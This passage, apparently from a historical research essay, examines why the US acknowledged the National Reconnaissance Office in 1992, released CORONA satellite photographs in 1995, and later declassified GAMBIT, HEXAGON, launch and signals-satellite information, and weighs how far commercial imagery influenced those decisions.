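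The security staff disagreed with the idea. A working paper of 28 May included a "Security Alternative Position", which Richelson reads as a sign that they would have preferred the NRO to remain covert. A second paper that day assumed the change would happen and listed four big issues. The NRO had to decide how much of its structure to reveal, how far to relax the compartments so that military users could see more, how to handle freedom-of-information requests, and how to keep what the paper called the good aspects of the NRO. The last issue echoed the 1974 worry about normal management.

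On 30 July Faga sent his recommendations to Cheney and Gates. He cited the Fuhrman panel and the Senate Intelligence Committee, and attached an account of the consequences in ten areas. His superiors accepted most of the recommendations but rejected some that mainly concerned signals intelligence.

Gates was willing, but Cheney took longer to persuade. As Faga remembered it, Cheney objected that the government could never take back an acknowledgement that turned out to be a mistake. Faga thought this was a legitimate concern. In making his case, Faga told him a story about his own son, a new naval officer. After a home-town newspaper printed an article about Faga and the NRO, security officers briefed the son on the secret so that he would know what to do if shipmates asked. That evening the son told his father that the briefing had gone well, except that he "never could figure out what the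 secret was".

Faga made his case to both men in person on 2 September. The next day Gates wrote to Cheney that certain information about the NRO no longer required protection, and on 15 September he specified which information. The acting defense secretary signed the declassification on 17 September, and the Department of Defense announced it the next day in a one-page *Memorandum for Correspondents* (1992). The memorandum confirmed that the NRO existed, belonged to the Defense Department and collected intelligence from space and from aircraft. It also named three officials and gave a Pentagon address and telephone number.

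### Why the arguments won in 1992

Richelson names four factors behind the decision: much wider use of satellite products in government, pressure from the Senate committee, Faga's view that the agency's name did not meet the test for classification, and the Fuhrman panel's advice. Faga's view cannot explain the timing, because officials had reached the same view in 1979 and had nearly reached it in 1974. The panel's advice gave Gates and Faga an occasion to act, but Faga, at least, had made up his mind long before.

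Faga put the most weight on a newer reason, the wider use of satellites. Film satellites had mainly served analysts in Washington, who could wait for a capsule to come down. Later satellites sent their data to the ground almost immediately, so a commander could use it during a battle. The forces who wanted this data generally worked at the Secret level, without access to the satellite compartments. Faga concluded that they had to know at least who the NRO was and what it did, and be able to practise with its systems in exercises. The announcement supports his account. It named three people, including Rear Admiral Daniel March, the deputy director for military support, and listed planning and conducting military operations among the NRO's purposes.

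Faga also thought that classifying the NRO's existence made real secrets harder to protect. He told Cheney that its existence was "classified, but it's not secret", and called this corrosive. Members of Congress found it hard to take the office's security needs seriously when the first thing it asked them to protect was something everyone knew. The 1974 reviewers had made the same point, but fewer people had to work around the rule then.

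The pressure from the Senate is harder to measure. Faga cited the committee's view to Cheney and Gates, and Laurie says the committee encouraged the release. It had leverage, since it helped set the NRO's budget and had been pressing Faga for years to bring his scattered staff together. But Laurie says the committee was following similar recommendations from several NRO officials, so the idea did not start in Congress.

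#### Commercial imagery

Richelson's summaries of the 1992 memos do not mention commercial imagery, and neither does his list of reasons. This suggests that private competition did not force the decision, since the officials preparing it should have discussed the competitors if it had. But the summaries are short, and the released version of Faga's record of the 2 September meeting omits the other officials' views. Someone may have brought up commercial satellites in the discussion of foreign reactions, where they would have been most relevant.

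Commercial satellites came up in Faga's interview when he was discussing objections from other countries. Those objections had been the main remaining worry, but he thought it had lost most of its force because so many countries were now photographing the Earth from space. The interviewer asked whether he meant even the commercial world. Faga said yes, that some commercial imagery was of reconnaissance quality, and that other governments seemed to accept it reasonably well. He did not give commercial imagery as a reason for acknowledging the agency.

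Openly sold satellite images did help to remove a diplomatic objection, although most of them came from government programmes such as Landsat and France's SPOT. In 1974 the reviewers had noted that some countries questioned the right to observe them from space, and that the complaints focused on ERTS, the civil American satellite later renamed Landsat 1. Brazil had proposed a treaty at the United Nations to regulate such observation, and the reviewers feared that openly admitting to spying from orbit would bring more complaints, or even a ban. Nearly two decades of openly sold images had made either reaction much less likely. The United States consulted Britain and Australia before the announcement, and both encouraged it. Faga recalled only a couple of comments afterwards from foreign military attachés.

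Commercial satellite pictures could not have exposed the secret itself, because a picture of an airfield doesn't reveal which office runs the government's satellites. Journalists and a congressional committee had already revealed that by 1973. In any case, the first American company to seek a licence for a high-resolution satellite did not apply until the month Faga sent his memo.

#### The Cold War and the Gulf War

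The collapse of the Soviet Union may have contributed to the decision, since it came in December 1991, three months before Gates set up the Fuhrman panel. The Black Vault quotes another task force, which advised Gates in September 1992 that missing any single event would now be less catastrophic than when the Soviet Union was the main concern. These lower stakes could have made officials more relaxed about secrecy in general.

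But fear of the Soviet reaction had eased long before, as the 1974 reviewers noted. Turner and Mark wanted to declassify the name in 1979, when relations were poor, and Faga reached the same view before the Berlin Wall opened. The end of the Cold War probably mattered more through its effect on budgets and Congress. Laurie describes legislators looking for a "peace dividend" and an NRO that had to keep explaining why it still needed expensive satellites. The agency had something to gain from arguing its case in public, and bills to reorganise intelligence had put its future in question.

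The Gulf War of early 1991 fits Faga's argument about military users so well that the interviewer asked him whether it had been the driving force. Faga said no, because he had held his view since before the war. His answer is good evidence about his own reasons, but weaker evidence about those of the people he had to convince. According to Laurie, satellite support had become fundamental to American warfare by then, and the NRO set up an office for military users in 1992 in response to the war's lessons. The war must have made the demand harder to dismiss, but it did not settle the matter, since Cheney had run the Pentagon throughout the war and was still the more reluctant of the two men.

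### What stayed secret

The announcement ended by stating that no other information about the NRO had been declassified. Officials had considered but decided against releasing the office's structure and the names of its directorate chiefs. They also left the satellites that intercepted signals out of the announcement. Richelson notes that the announcement did not lead to the release of information about particular photographic or signals satellites, and that the NRO did not begin to acknowledge its launches until December 1996.

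Most of the staff also had to keep their affiliation secret. On the day of the announcement, Faga told them their connection with the NRO was still compartmented information, and that in public they should continue to name only their parent organisation, such as the Air Force or the Navy. Guidance issued three days earlier had covered which entrances to use to avoid being seen by reporters. The State Department told its embassies to answer questions only with what was in the press release.

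The reviewers of 1974 had doubted that the government could name the NRO and its leaders but keep its structure secret for long. They remarked that the only organisations known in that way were "nefarious groups such as the Mafia". They were partly right, because the NRO released details of its organisation within a few years of the 1992 acknowledgement. One disclosure did lead to others, as Helms had warned, though officials chose to make each one.

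Acknowledgement also created a legal problem, because the public could now send the NRO requests for its records. The NRO (2006) told the National Archives that it had set up an office to handle them. The Pentagon's general counsel, David Addington, drafted a letter to the speaker of the House proposing a National Reconnaissance Office Security Act, which would have exempted the NRO from disclosing its organisation, its functions and its files on foreign intelligence collection. Nobody introduced the bill, but Congress enacted much of it through other laws. A law of 24 October 1992, five weeks after the announcement, protected the names, titles, salaries and number of the NRO's staff from disclosure (U.S. Code, 2019). The NRO now relies on two broader statutes, one covering its organisation, functions and personnel, and the other exempting its operational files from freedom-of-information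 searches.

The statute on organisation and staff protects whole categories of information, whereas classification depends on expected damage. The NRO can therefore refuse to release a staff list without showing that doing so would harm anyone.

The fear that the NRO would be managed like a normal agency also came true, at least for a while. Since 1991 the contractor Rockwell had been building the NRO a headquarters in Chantilly, Virginia, under Rockwell's name to hide the real occupant. In 1994 senators accused the NRO of concealing the project's size and its cost, which eventually came to about $310 million. Their hearings grew into an examination of how the office handled money. Some people blamed the acknowledgement for this scrutiny. Faga thought it would probably have come anyway, since people in Congress and the White House had been talking freely about the NRO for years, and found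 it "all the more fun" because it was supposed to be a secret.

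## Why were the CORONA photographs released in 1995?

The government released the photographs because environmental scientists wanted them and a review had found that they no longer revealed anything harmful. Officials could have given both reasons years earlier, but the end of the Cold War made them more willing to release the photographs, and Al Gore kept pressing for it, first as a senator and then as vice president. Commercial imagery played a small part in the case for release and was also one of the arguments against it.

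### Two task forces

Scientists had tried before. In 1978 President Carter, acting on his science adviser's advice, asked the CIA to form a group that would look into declassifying imagery. The agency concluded that it was too soon and released nothing. This account comes from *The MEDEA Program* by D. James Baker and Linda Zall, who both worked on the later attempt that succeeded, Baker as a scientist and Zall as a CIA officer.

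Gore took up the idea in 1990. He and another senator, Sam Nunn, introduced a bill to move substantial defence and intelligence resources into ecological research, and he asked the CIA and the NRO to consider releasing environmental information from their secret archives. According to *Environmental security intelligence* (2021), a history of the scientists who advised the agencies, the hydrologist Jeff Dozier had caught Gore's attention by writing about how reconnaissance pictures could help science. Robert Gates replied for the CIA in January 1992, cautiously supporting the request, and later that year an Environmental Task Force of about 70 scientists began work.

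The scientists received high-level clearances so that they could study the satellites' orbits and sensors as well as the pictures. Much of the imagery showed military targets and was of little use to them. The oceanographer Walter Munk told Zall that he needed to see some of the ocean if she wanted him to evaluate the images for oceanography. The agencies agreed to take about 1,800 new images of subjects such as sea ice, glaciers and forests, though at first only the cleared scientists could look at them.

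Gates formed a second group, the Classification Review Task Force, to examine whether releasing any of the archived satellite imagery to the public was feasible, according to Ruffner (1996). His *Declassification's Great Leap Forward* is the fullest account of the group's work. Kevin Ruffner was a CIA historian preparing a book of CORONA documents at the time, so he saw much of the process himself.

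McDonald, who helped with the declassification, describes a more practical origin. General Norman Schwarzkopf, the American commander in the Gulf War, had praised satellite pictures but questioned how available they were. The Central Imagery Office, a new agency that led the task force, wanted to get pictures to military users by taking them out of the security compartments that restricted access. The old film was secondary. So the military demand that had helped bring the NRO into the open in 1992 also prompted the review that released CORONA.

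By early 1994 the task force had concluded that releasing all the imagery from the KH-1 to KH-6 cameras would not threaten national security. The KH-5 flew on ARGON, a mapping satellite, and the KH-6 flew on LANYARD, an attempt at sharper pictures that had only one partly successful mission, in 1963. The rest were CORONA cameras. Ruffner says that interest in Congress and the environmental scientists' work encouraged the reviewers to recommend full release to a public archive.

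Their recommendations may have gone further. Secrecy & Government Bulletin's *WWII Files Declassified in Bulk* (1994) reported that the task force also wanted to downgrade almost all current imagery to Secret and declassify imagery from film-return systems more than 20 years old. Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists, a critic of government secrecy, wrote the newsletter. If he described the second proposal correctly, it could have covered some pictures from GAMBIT, which remained secret for years afterwards.

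### A year of obstacles

The finding was awkward for the intelligence agencies. Releasing the film meant admitting that the United States had photographed friendly countries for decades as well as hostile ones, and that the satellites had photographed the United States itself, which might look like domestic spying. Baker and Zall write that by law the satellites collected nothing over the country, but the NRO did photograph test targets there to measure its cameras. Anyone who studied the pictures would also learn something about the equipment that took them.

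According to Ruffner, the most persistent worry was about the Freedom of Information Act. Once the government had released pictures from one set of satellites, the public could ask for pictures from the next, and the agencies would have to explain why those were different. Some requests were easy to refuse, such as one in the CIA's 1993 log from a person who wanted a satellite photo of his car accident. But officials took the wider risk seriously enough to draft legislation to prevent it.

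Aftergood reported another obstacle to the release. Some people in industry feared that if the CIA put large quantities of old photographs in the archives, it would distort the market for medium- to high-resolution commercial images. American companies were then raising money for satellites they had not yet launched. They had some reason to worry, since officials had earlier suggested selling declassified government photographs instead of licensing private satellites. The industry objection counts against the idea that private capability forced the release, because if it had any effect, it kept the photographs secret for longer. Ruffner does not mention it, though, so it may not have caused much delay.

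The CIA's historians had meanwhile been planning a conference on satellite intelligence, originally scheduled for February 1994. The plans were nearly complete by June, when lawyers for the intelligence agencies, after reviewing the whole proposal, advised that only the president, not the CIA director, could declassify a satellite system. Planning stopped, and the decision moved to the White House.

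The CORONA release had to wait behind other secrecy decisions. An order releasing about 44 million pages of older records, meant for the anniversary of D-Day in June 1994, did not appear until 10 November. The White House was also rewriting the general rules on classification to add a 25-year limit on most secrets, and the draft had been under discussion for more than a year. Gordon MacDonald, the geophysicist who chaired the environmental group, told Aftergood that orders on imagery had been with the National Security Council for months.

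CORONA was then part of the general order. Gore separated the two and pushed for an order that covered only the satellite imagery. This brought the release forward by less than two months, because Clinton signed the general order on 17 April 1995 (Information Security Oversight Office, *FY 1994 Report to the President*, 1995). But in the autumn of 1994 nobody could have counted on the general order being signed so soon, and an order on old photographs gave the agencies much less to fight over than a reform of the whole system.

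### Executive Order 12951

Clinton signed the order, *Release of Imagery Acquired by Space-Based National Intelligence Reconnaissance Systems* (White House, 1995), on 22 February 1995, and Gore announced it at CIA headquarters two days later. The order's stated purpose was to release "certain scientifically or environmentally useful imagery". It gave the agencies 18 months to declassify all the CORONA, ARGON and LANYARD imagery, transfer it to the National Archives and send a copy to the US Geological Survey.

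The release comprised more than 800,000 photographs. Debra Gersh Hernandez reported in the trade magazine *Editor & Publisher* that, by the CIA's count, there were 2.1 million feet (640 kilometres) of film in 39,000 cans. The US Geological Survey's catalogue entry, *CORONA Satellite Photography*, now gives a total of more than 860,000 images. The public saw only four of the photographs at the ceremony.

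The order also required the CIA director to review, within five years, imagery from other obsolete satellites that had photographed broad areas on film. The director could set the timetable for reviewing imagery from any other obsolete system. All of this imagery was to stay secret until it was reviewed.

The wording of this last provision addressed the worry about freedom-of-information requests. The Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold material that an executive order keeps secret under stated criteria. The criterion in Clinton's order was simply that the image came from any American reconnaissance satellite outside the three named programmes. The general classification order that followed in April required officials to be able to identify or describe the damage from disclosure, but the imagery order did not require them to do this for each picture. The imagery order was also,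 by its own terms, the exclusive system for releasing satellite imagery, and Gore said there was no plan to declassify current images automatically after a set number of years. The order that released the CORONA photographs therefore also gave the government a firmer legal basis for withholding later ones.

#### Reports and programme data

The order covered the photographs and data on the satellite's position when it took them. It did not cover the intelligence reports that analysts had written from the photographs, or the programme data. Ruffner needed both for his book but found that no procedure existed for declassifying them.

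In March a group of officials from several agencies spent two weeks going through his documents line by line. All of them had handled freedom-of-information requests, but none had released anything about satellites. Some pages contained codewords or financial details, and others drew on U-2 flights, whose photographs were still classified. When the package reached senior CIA officials in late April, the fear of setting a precedent came up again, but Brian Latell, who ran the CIA's centre for historical study, persuaded them. Admiral William Studeman, the agency's acting director, approved the book on 7 May, 16 days before the revived conference opened.

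On 14 April the NRO's director, Jeffrey Harris, made a broader request, asking Studeman for authority to release most of the programme data on the three systems. He argued in the NRO's *Release of the CORONA, ARGON, and LANYARD Programmatic Data* (1995) that declassifying the pictures had already revealed some of this information, and that it was now "almost impossible to continue blanket protection". Studeman agreed five days later, in the CIA's *Release of the CORONA, ARGON, and LANYARD Programmatic Data* (1995). Harris had used the first disclosure to justify a second, which was the "slippery slope" that Richard Helms had feared.

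Harris's staff had drawn up rules for deciding what to hold back, the *Guidelines for Review of Programmatic Data Associated with Deactivated Imaging Satellite Reconnaissance*. Reviewers had to consider four things about each kind of information:

- whether the technology was still advanced, or was as ordinary as a commercial product
- whether it revealed intelligence methods still in use
- whether releasing it would damage relations with other governments
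- whether it was old enough to have lost its importance.

The guidelines still protected details of the cover story and the security plans. They also protected the fact that Kodak had secretly processed the film, which may be why *Air & Space Forces Magazine* wrote that year that CIA officers had developed it. The NRO reasoned that if Kodak's role were revealed, the company could lose customers and become reluctant to take on secret work again.

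The CIA also deleted CORONA's total cost from the documents it published. Secrecy & Government Bulletin's *CIA Holds Landmark Symposium on CORONA* (1995) quotes an official explaining that an enemy might use the cost of a programme that had ended 23 years earlier to work out the cost of current satellites. But John McMahon, a former deputy director of the CIA, told the symposium that the total was $850 million.

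### What scientists did with the photographs

The photographs were valuable to science mainly because they were old. Landsat's record of the Earth's surface begins in 1972, the year CORONA stopped, so the release extended the record back by about 12 years, in much finer detail than Landsat's.

For the announcement, the CIA combined 17 CORONA photographs from August 1962 into a view of the whole Aral Sea, in Soviet Central Asia, and set it beside a weather satellite's image from 1994. The images showed how far the shoreline had retreated as irrigation took the water that fed the lake. McDonald cited estimates that the lake had lost one and a half times the volume of Lake Erie in 30 years. He also suggested that volcanologists could compare a 1962 picture of Klyuchevskaya, a volcano in Russia's far east, with images of its eruption in 1994.

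Glaciologists also used the archive. Robert Bindschadler used declassified Cold War images and newer ones to measure how fast an Antarctic ice stream was moving towards the ocean. Baker and Zall describe related work showing that the edges of such streams shift over time. Some researchers had predicted this on physical grounds, but many experts doubted it until they saw the declassified data.

The environmental task force became a standing advisory group called MEDEA, which pressed for the release of more pictures, both recent and old. By 1999 the agencies had published thousands of images derived from the current satellites, but only after reducing them to a resolution of one metre by a method designed to stop anyone from recovering the original detail. CORONA's film did not need this treatment. In August 1996 the Christian Science Monitor's *Post-Cold-War Partners* reported that some scientists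 questioned how useful the data would be, while some intelligence officials thought the scientists' access might interfere with intelligence work.

### Testing the official reasons

Officials consistently gave much the same reasons for the release. In *Early Satellites in US Intelligence*, Studeman (1995) said at the ceremony that the satellites were obsolete and that their film could help environmentalists, other scientists and historians. He added that secrecy for current satellites was still critical. Gore's office also cited the end of the Cold War in the White House's *Vice President Joins CIA Director to Declassify Satellite Imagery* (1995).

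Obsolescence explains why the release was safe, but not why it happened in 1995, since CORONA was already obsolete when it stopped flying in 1972. Officials considered declassifying it that year to show that the United States could monitor its new arms treaty with the Soviet Union, and had a film made for possible public showing. Around that time Helms, then CIA director, put a CORONA camera in a secret display and said he hoped it could one day go to the Smithsonian Institution. The Smithsonian asked for it in 1973, in 1976, in the early 1980s and again in 1990. According to McDonald, each CIA director refused, citing intelligence sources and methods and national space policy. By 1990 the camera had been out of use for 18 years, so it cannot have become much more obsolete by 1994, when the review found its pictures harmless.

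The scientific case was not new either, as Carter's failed attempt shows. But in the 1990s it had a sponsor who became vice president around the time of the review and could take the matter up when the lawyers sent it to the White House. The NRO's *Climate Change* (2021) goes further and says the reviewers concluded that the pictures' value for studying the climate outweighed the need to protect old technology. That is a later summary by an agency advertising its environmental work. Ruffner, writing a year after the event, says the reviewers found no threat to weigh against the benefits.

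The end of the Cold War best explains why the government changed its mind after 1990. It removed the satellites' main target and led the CIA to look for new uses for its archives. The government also acknowledged the NRO in 1992, which helped because officials could then say who had run the programme.

#### Commercial and Russian images

None of the three sources, Studeman's speech, the order and Ruffner's account, mentions commercial or Russian imagery. The NRO's press release, *President Orders Declassification of Historic Satellite Imagery* (1995), mentions only Landsat, whose late start made the older film useful.

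The best evidence that the commercial market influenced the decision comes from McDonald. He wrote shortly after the order that the task force had judged the earliest satellites technologically unsophisticated, both by the intelligence agencies' standards and by those of "what is becoming available in the commercial market". He had followed the review closely, so the reviewers probably did make the commercial comparison. But he listed it after the comparison with the government's own newer satellites, and it concerned future commercial images, since he considered CORONA's still better than those on sale.

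John Deutch, the new CIA director, told the May conference that "the rapid pace of technological change" had made the decision much easier, though Clinton had made it before Deutch took the job. Deutch may have had commercial satellites in mind, but his remark applies equally well to the NRO's own progress since 1972. The NRO's guidelines name commercial products as one side of one of their four tests, but the guidelines governed documents about the satellites and came into use after the president had released the pictures.

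Clinton's order released pictures from the ARGON and LANYARD cameras on the same day as CORONA's, which is another reason to doubt that the commercial market prompted the release. ARGON's mapping pictures were so coarse that the first Landsat roughly matched them in 1972. LANYARD's resolution was four to six feet, equivalent to pixels of 0.6 to 0.9 metres, and pictures matching the sharpest of these were not openly sold until 2001. If the government had been declassifying pictures as the market caught up, it would have released ARGON's two decades earlier and held LANYARD's back.

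Age does not fully explain which photographs were released either. GAMBIT's KH-7 last flew in 1967, five years before CORONA ended, yet the order left its photographs secret. Other GAMBIT satellites, with a better camera, flew until 1984, which may have made officials more protective of the whole programme. But the later KH-7 photographs were also about three times as sharp as CORONA's best and far sharper than anything on sale in 1995, so the images available commercially may have influenced the decision on GAMBIT more than the decision on CORONA.

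## Did commercial imagery decide what was released after 1995?

Commercial imagery influenced one decision, about which photographs to release from GAMBIT and HEXAGON, the satellites that followed CORONA. In 2000 officials agreed to release pictures they thought were about as sharp as those on sale, and to keep the sharper ones secret. But they had started planning the release before any company sold such pictures, and in 2011 the government began publishing spy photographs that commercial satellites still cannot match. It disclosed other secrets in the same years, such as its launches and some of its eavesdropping satellites, for reasons that had little to do with the image market.

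### Launches that outsiders could identify

Until December 1996 the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) did not say which rockets carried its current satellites. Outsiders could usually work it out because, as Richelson explains, the government labelled a launch as classified, the launch site was another clue, and amateur observers could often determine the orbit. The NRO's *Cover, Deception, and Perception Related to NRO Launches* (1995), an unfinished study of how well the agency had disguised its launches, observed that press speculation had moved from vague descriptions of a satellite's mission to naming the satellite.

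On 18 December 1996 Keith Hall, the NRO's acting director, told staff that the next rocket from Vandenberg Air Force Base would openly carry an NRO satellite. Hall wrote in *NRO Launch Declassified* (1996) that the decision "officially acknowledges something which is already obvious". He thought that giving up "open secrets" would make the rest of the security system more credible. Martin Faga had made the same argument about the agency's name four years earlier.

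Hall also had to persuade other parts of the government. In a letter to them, included in the NRO's *Implementation Plan for NRO Launch Declassification* (1997), he wrote that people could already deduce from public facts which launches were the NRO's, so admitting it would not add much risk. He thought more efficient launch operations were worth the extra attention that the publicity might attract from adversaries. The NRO also faced political pressure. *NRO Launch Declassification* (1996), a message to the NRO's managers, said that the administration and Congress both wanted more openness, and that an advisory group called the Jeremiah panel had urged "aggressive action on further declassification".

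The launches are the clearest case of the government dropping a secret because keeping it had become pointless. Private competitors had no part in this. Hobbyists and reporters had exposed the launches, and a large rocket had been hard to hide for more than thirty years.

The NRO also gave up very little. It kept the new satellite's mission and technical details secret, along with all its past launches except those of CORONA, ARGON and LANYARD. If reporters said that the orbit revealed the type of satellite, its press officers were to answer that this "would be speculative". In March 1997 the NRO declassified more about its launch staff and bases, and it told employees in *Declassification of NRO Launch and Associated Facts* (1997) that there would be no public announcement.

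The NRO treated its ground stations in a similar way in 2008. Newspapers and books had long identified stations in Virginia, Colorado, New Mexico, Australia and Britain. The NRO now admitted that it had a presence at these places but did not say what it did there.

### The 1997 plan

GAMBIT flew the KH-7 camera and then the sharper KH-8. HEXAGON's KH-9 had two camera systems. The main one took wide, detailed photographs for intelligence, and on 12 missions a second, coarser camera took pictures for making maps.

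Clinton's 1995 order on CORONA also required a review of other obsolete satellites that photographed broad areas on film, which meant HEXAGON. George Tenet, then acting head of the CIA, assigned the review in the Director of Central Intelligence's *Imagery Declassification* (1996) and told the reviewers to release as many pictures as national defence and foreign policy allowed.

Hall wanted to go further. In the NRO's *HEXAGON and GAMBIT Declassification Initiative* (1997), sent that March, he proposed to declassify technical and operational details of both programmes within the year, along with selected photographs, which he considered essential. The NRO would show the photographs at a ceremony in October, before its annual Family Day, and help host a scholarly conference in 1998. Richelson describes the plan as similar in scope to the CORONA release. Hall's wording was more cautious, since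 he asked for "appropriate" details and selected photographs, but his plan covered all three cameras.

*Declassification of KH-7 and -9 Technology* (1997), an August memo to Tenet from the Executive Director for Intelligence Community Affairs, gave the approaching fiftieth anniversaries of the CIA and the Air Force as the main reason for declassification. The secondary reason was to publicise the satellites' role in the Cold War. The memo did not list competition from commercial satellites as a reason.

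Commercial availability was a factor in the rules for deciding what to withhold. Hall's formal request, the NRO's *Declassification Authority for Select Programmatic Materials* (1997), came with the tests the NRO had used for CORONA. One was whether the technology was now an ordinary commercial product. The rules also protected information that would save a foreign government much of the cost of building a similar system. Commercial availability matters to that test too, because a government that can buy a technology gains less from reading about an old version of it.

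In August the members of the interagency committee on imagery were comfortable with the NRO's request. The work took more than 14 years. Planners had expected it to take seven months, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Some Historical Intelligence Satellite Imagery Declassified*.

### The objections

According to Richelson, the main obstacle to release was the sharpness of the KH-8 and KH-9 pictures, which showed more detail than even the commercial satellites then nearing launch would. Some officials also objected to releasing any pictures of Israel. The agencies have blacked out many of the reasons in the surviving letters, so he had to infer part of his explanation.

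The State Department preferred to move in stages. Abington (1998), the acting head of its intelligence bureau, wrote to Tenet in September that the government could release all the mapping film at once, without risk, and the KH-7 film with exceptions that are still blacked out. He wrote that one advantage of starting with these films was that the government could confirm that foreign reactions would not be extreme enough to make it restrict commercial imaging. A deletion cuts that sentence off, so it is unclear whether Abington expected other governments to object to the old photographs or to the new commercial ones. In either case, he wanted to learn how they would react before the government released the sharper film.

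Abington also gave a good argument for releasing everything. If the United States withheld pictures that might endanger its own security but released pictures of other countries, it would be asking those countries to accept risks it refused to take itself. A blanket release, like CORONA's, avoided this problem.

In his 1998 reply as Director of Central Intelligence, Tenet noted the department's advice to postpone a final decision on the KH-9 film. Richelson thinks the advice referred to film from the main camera, "almost certainly" because its resolution of one to two feet showed finer detail than any picture the public could get.

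In October the CIA (1998) agreed to the release of all the KH-7 pictures, although two regional divisions of its clandestine service objected. The agency added that this decision did not commit it to releasing every picture from any other satellite. The fear of setting a precedent, which had slowed the CORONA release, remained.

The CIA agreed on 16 October 1998, 11 months before the launch of the commercial satellite Ikonos. The sharpest pictures then on sale were Russian and coarser than the KH-7's. Officials were therefore not responding to pictures that anyone could already buy, though they knew that Ikonos was coming, which may have reassured them.

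### The compromise of 2000

Uncertain funding caused some of the next delay. In January 2000 the National Imagery and Mapping Agency, which was in charge of the review, reported in *Declassification of KH-7 and KH-9 Mapping (Frame) Camera Imagery* (2000) that nobody opposed releasing the KH-7 film. The agency had kept its release plan "intentionally vague" because it was not sure it would have the money. A Senate initiative, "Imagery for Citizens", then provided some. In March Tenet, the Director of Central Intelligence, told the agency in *KH-7 and KH-9 Declassification* (2000) to go ahead, and asked for a list of the risks and a plan for spending the money.

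The best evidence that commercial imagery affected the outcome is a memo of 14 June 2000, *Declassification of Old Satellite Imagery* (Roy, 2000), sent to Secretary of State Madeleine Albright by Stapleton Roy, who by then headed the State Department's intelligence bureau. Roy gave the KH-7's best resolution as 0.6 metres, slightly better than Ikonos at 0.82 metres. He argued for release because the film was more than 30 years old and similar to the Ikonos pictures, and added that other governments had not reacted badly to commercial images. Pictures comparable in quality to the mapping film had covered the globe for over 15 years. Albright approved within two days.

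So a senior official did compare a secret camera with a commercial satellite and use the result to argue for release, but he seems to have got the comparison wrong. The KH-7's 0.6 metres is a film resolution, which has to be halved to compare it with Ikonos's pixel size, so the best KH-7 pictures were nearly three times as sharp as those from Ikonos. Companies did not match them until about 2014. Officials who believed they were releasing pictures about as sharp as those on sale were releasing much sharper ones.

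Roy's remark about foreign reactions was probably as important as the one about sharpness. In 1998 the State Department had worried about diplomatic consequences, but by 2000 detailed Ikonos pictures of other countries had been on sale for months without causing a crisis. Faga had described a similar effect when he explained why foreign objections no longer kept the government from acknowledging the NRO.

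Tenet approved a partial release on 25 October 2000. It covered most of the KH-7 pictures, those from the KH-9's mapping camera and descriptions of the two cameras. The names GAMBIT and HEXAGON stayed secret, as did the pictures from the KH-8 and the KH-9's main camera. The government also withheld the KH-7 pictures of Israel, because a law barred it from declassifying images of that country that were sharper than those sold by foreign companies. At the time, it put the resolution of those commercial images at two metres.

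In 2000, Tenet decided to release the film, the year before the launch of QuickBird, the first commercial satellite to match the early KH-7. The public dates are misleading because the film did not reach the National Archives until 20 September 2002, which makes it look as if the government waited for commercial satellites to catch up.

### The rest of GAMBIT and HEXAGON

In April 2010 another NRO director, Bruce Carlson, revived Hall's original plan, proposing to declassify the two names, the remaining cameras and most of the programme data. He gave his reasons in the NRO's *Declassification of GAMBIT and HEXAGON Imaging Systems and Selected Programmatic Data* (2010). A risk assessment had convinced him that the NRO could safely release much more if it did so in stages. He also said the release would serve President Obama's transparency policy, raise morale and form a major part of the NRO's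 fiftieth anniversary in 2011, but he did not argue that commercial satellites had caught up.

In July the acting director of national intelligence declassified only the names and the fact that they referred to film satellites. Carlson objected that the wording seemed to take the final decision away from him. The new director, James Clapper, conceded the point in September, and Carlson approved the release in June 2011. On 17 September the NRO displayed the satellites for one day at a Smithsonian museum in Virginia (Guillemette, 2011, *Declassified spysat exhibit reveals rare look at Cold War space program*).

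The photographs belonged to a different agency, so the histories the NRO published that month had most of their pictures blacked out. In December the NRO posted new versions with many KH-8 and KH-9 images. The details that stayed secret included work with foreign partners and anything that would reveal facts about later satellites.

Commercial imagery had improved since 2000 but still did not match the KH-8 or the best of the KH-9, so commercial parity cannot explain why the government changed its mind. Age may explain more of it. The last GAMBIT photographs were 16 years old when Tenet withheld them and 27 years old by 2011, past the 25-year mark for automatic declassification.

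### Was parity a ceiling or a trigger?

Commercial imagery could have prompted the government to release photographs soon after the market matched them, or led it to withhold any that the market had not yet matched. To test both possibilities, the table compares the dates, with film figures converted to pixels as before.

| Photographs | First released | Similar images openly available | Release compared with parity |
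|---|---|---|---|
| ARGON | 1995 | 1972 | 23 years later |
| KH-9 mapping camera | 2002 | About 1985 | About 17 years later |
| KH-1 (CORONA) | 1995 | Late 1980s | Several years later |
| KH-7, early | 2002 | 2001 | 1 year later |
| KH-4B (CORONA) | 1995 | Nearly by 1993, clearly by 1999 | About the same time |
| LANYARD, best | 1995 | 2001 | 6 years earlier |
| KH-7, late | 2002 | About 2014 | About 12 years earlier |
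| KH-9 main camera, best | 2011 | Not yet | Earlier |
| KH-8 | 2011 | Not yet | Earlier |

Parity with commercial imagery did not trigger releases, as ARGON's long wait had already suggested. The government also kept the KH-9's mapping pictures secret for about 17 years after similar ones became available. When a release did come close to parity, as with the early KH-7, officials had already decided on it.

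The case for a ceiling is better, and HEXAGON is a good test of it. The mapping camera and the main camera flew on the same satellites in the same years. In 2002 the government released the mapping camera's film and held back the main camera's. Since the films were the same age, the deciding factor was very likely sharpness. Officials could have worried about sharpness regardless of what was on the market, because a detailed picture reveals more about the camera and the target. But Roy compared both sets of film with images already available, so the market was at least one of the standards they used.

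The releases also suggest that the government limited how much detail it would make public. Clinton's order required a review of HEXAGON's film and set no deadline for GAMBIT's. The government nevertheless released film from GAMBIT's first camera and withheld most of HEXAGON's detailed pictures.

Parity was a loose limit, though, and it did not last. The late KH-7 pictures got past it, apparently because of a mistake about units, and by 2011 the government was no longer applying it to old film. It was a firm rule only for images of Israel, because Congress had written it into law.

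### Signals and radar

The NRO also disclosed the GRAB satellites, which first flew in June 1960, and their successor, POPPY. Both intercepted signals from Soviet and other radars. No company sold comparable data when the government declassified the satellites.

In August 1997 the director of the National Security Agency suggested releasing POPPY's history, arguing that the government had already admitted to collecting signals from space. The Naval Research Laboratory, which had built both systems, then asked to disclose GRAB at the laboratory's 75th anniversary in 1998. Hall could not get POPPY approved in time, so he separated the two releases. The CIA approved GRAB's release in May 1998, about seven months after the laboratory's request. POPPY, which had no such deadline, took until August 2005, eight years after the first proposal.

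QUILL, an experimental radar satellite, flew once, in December 1964. When someone requested its records in June 1999, the NRO would neither confirm nor deny that they existed. In 2008 the government admitted that it operated radar satellites, but the NRO's *Declassifying "Fact of" NRO Radar Satellite Reconnaissance* (2008) told staff that all details about the satellites remained classified.

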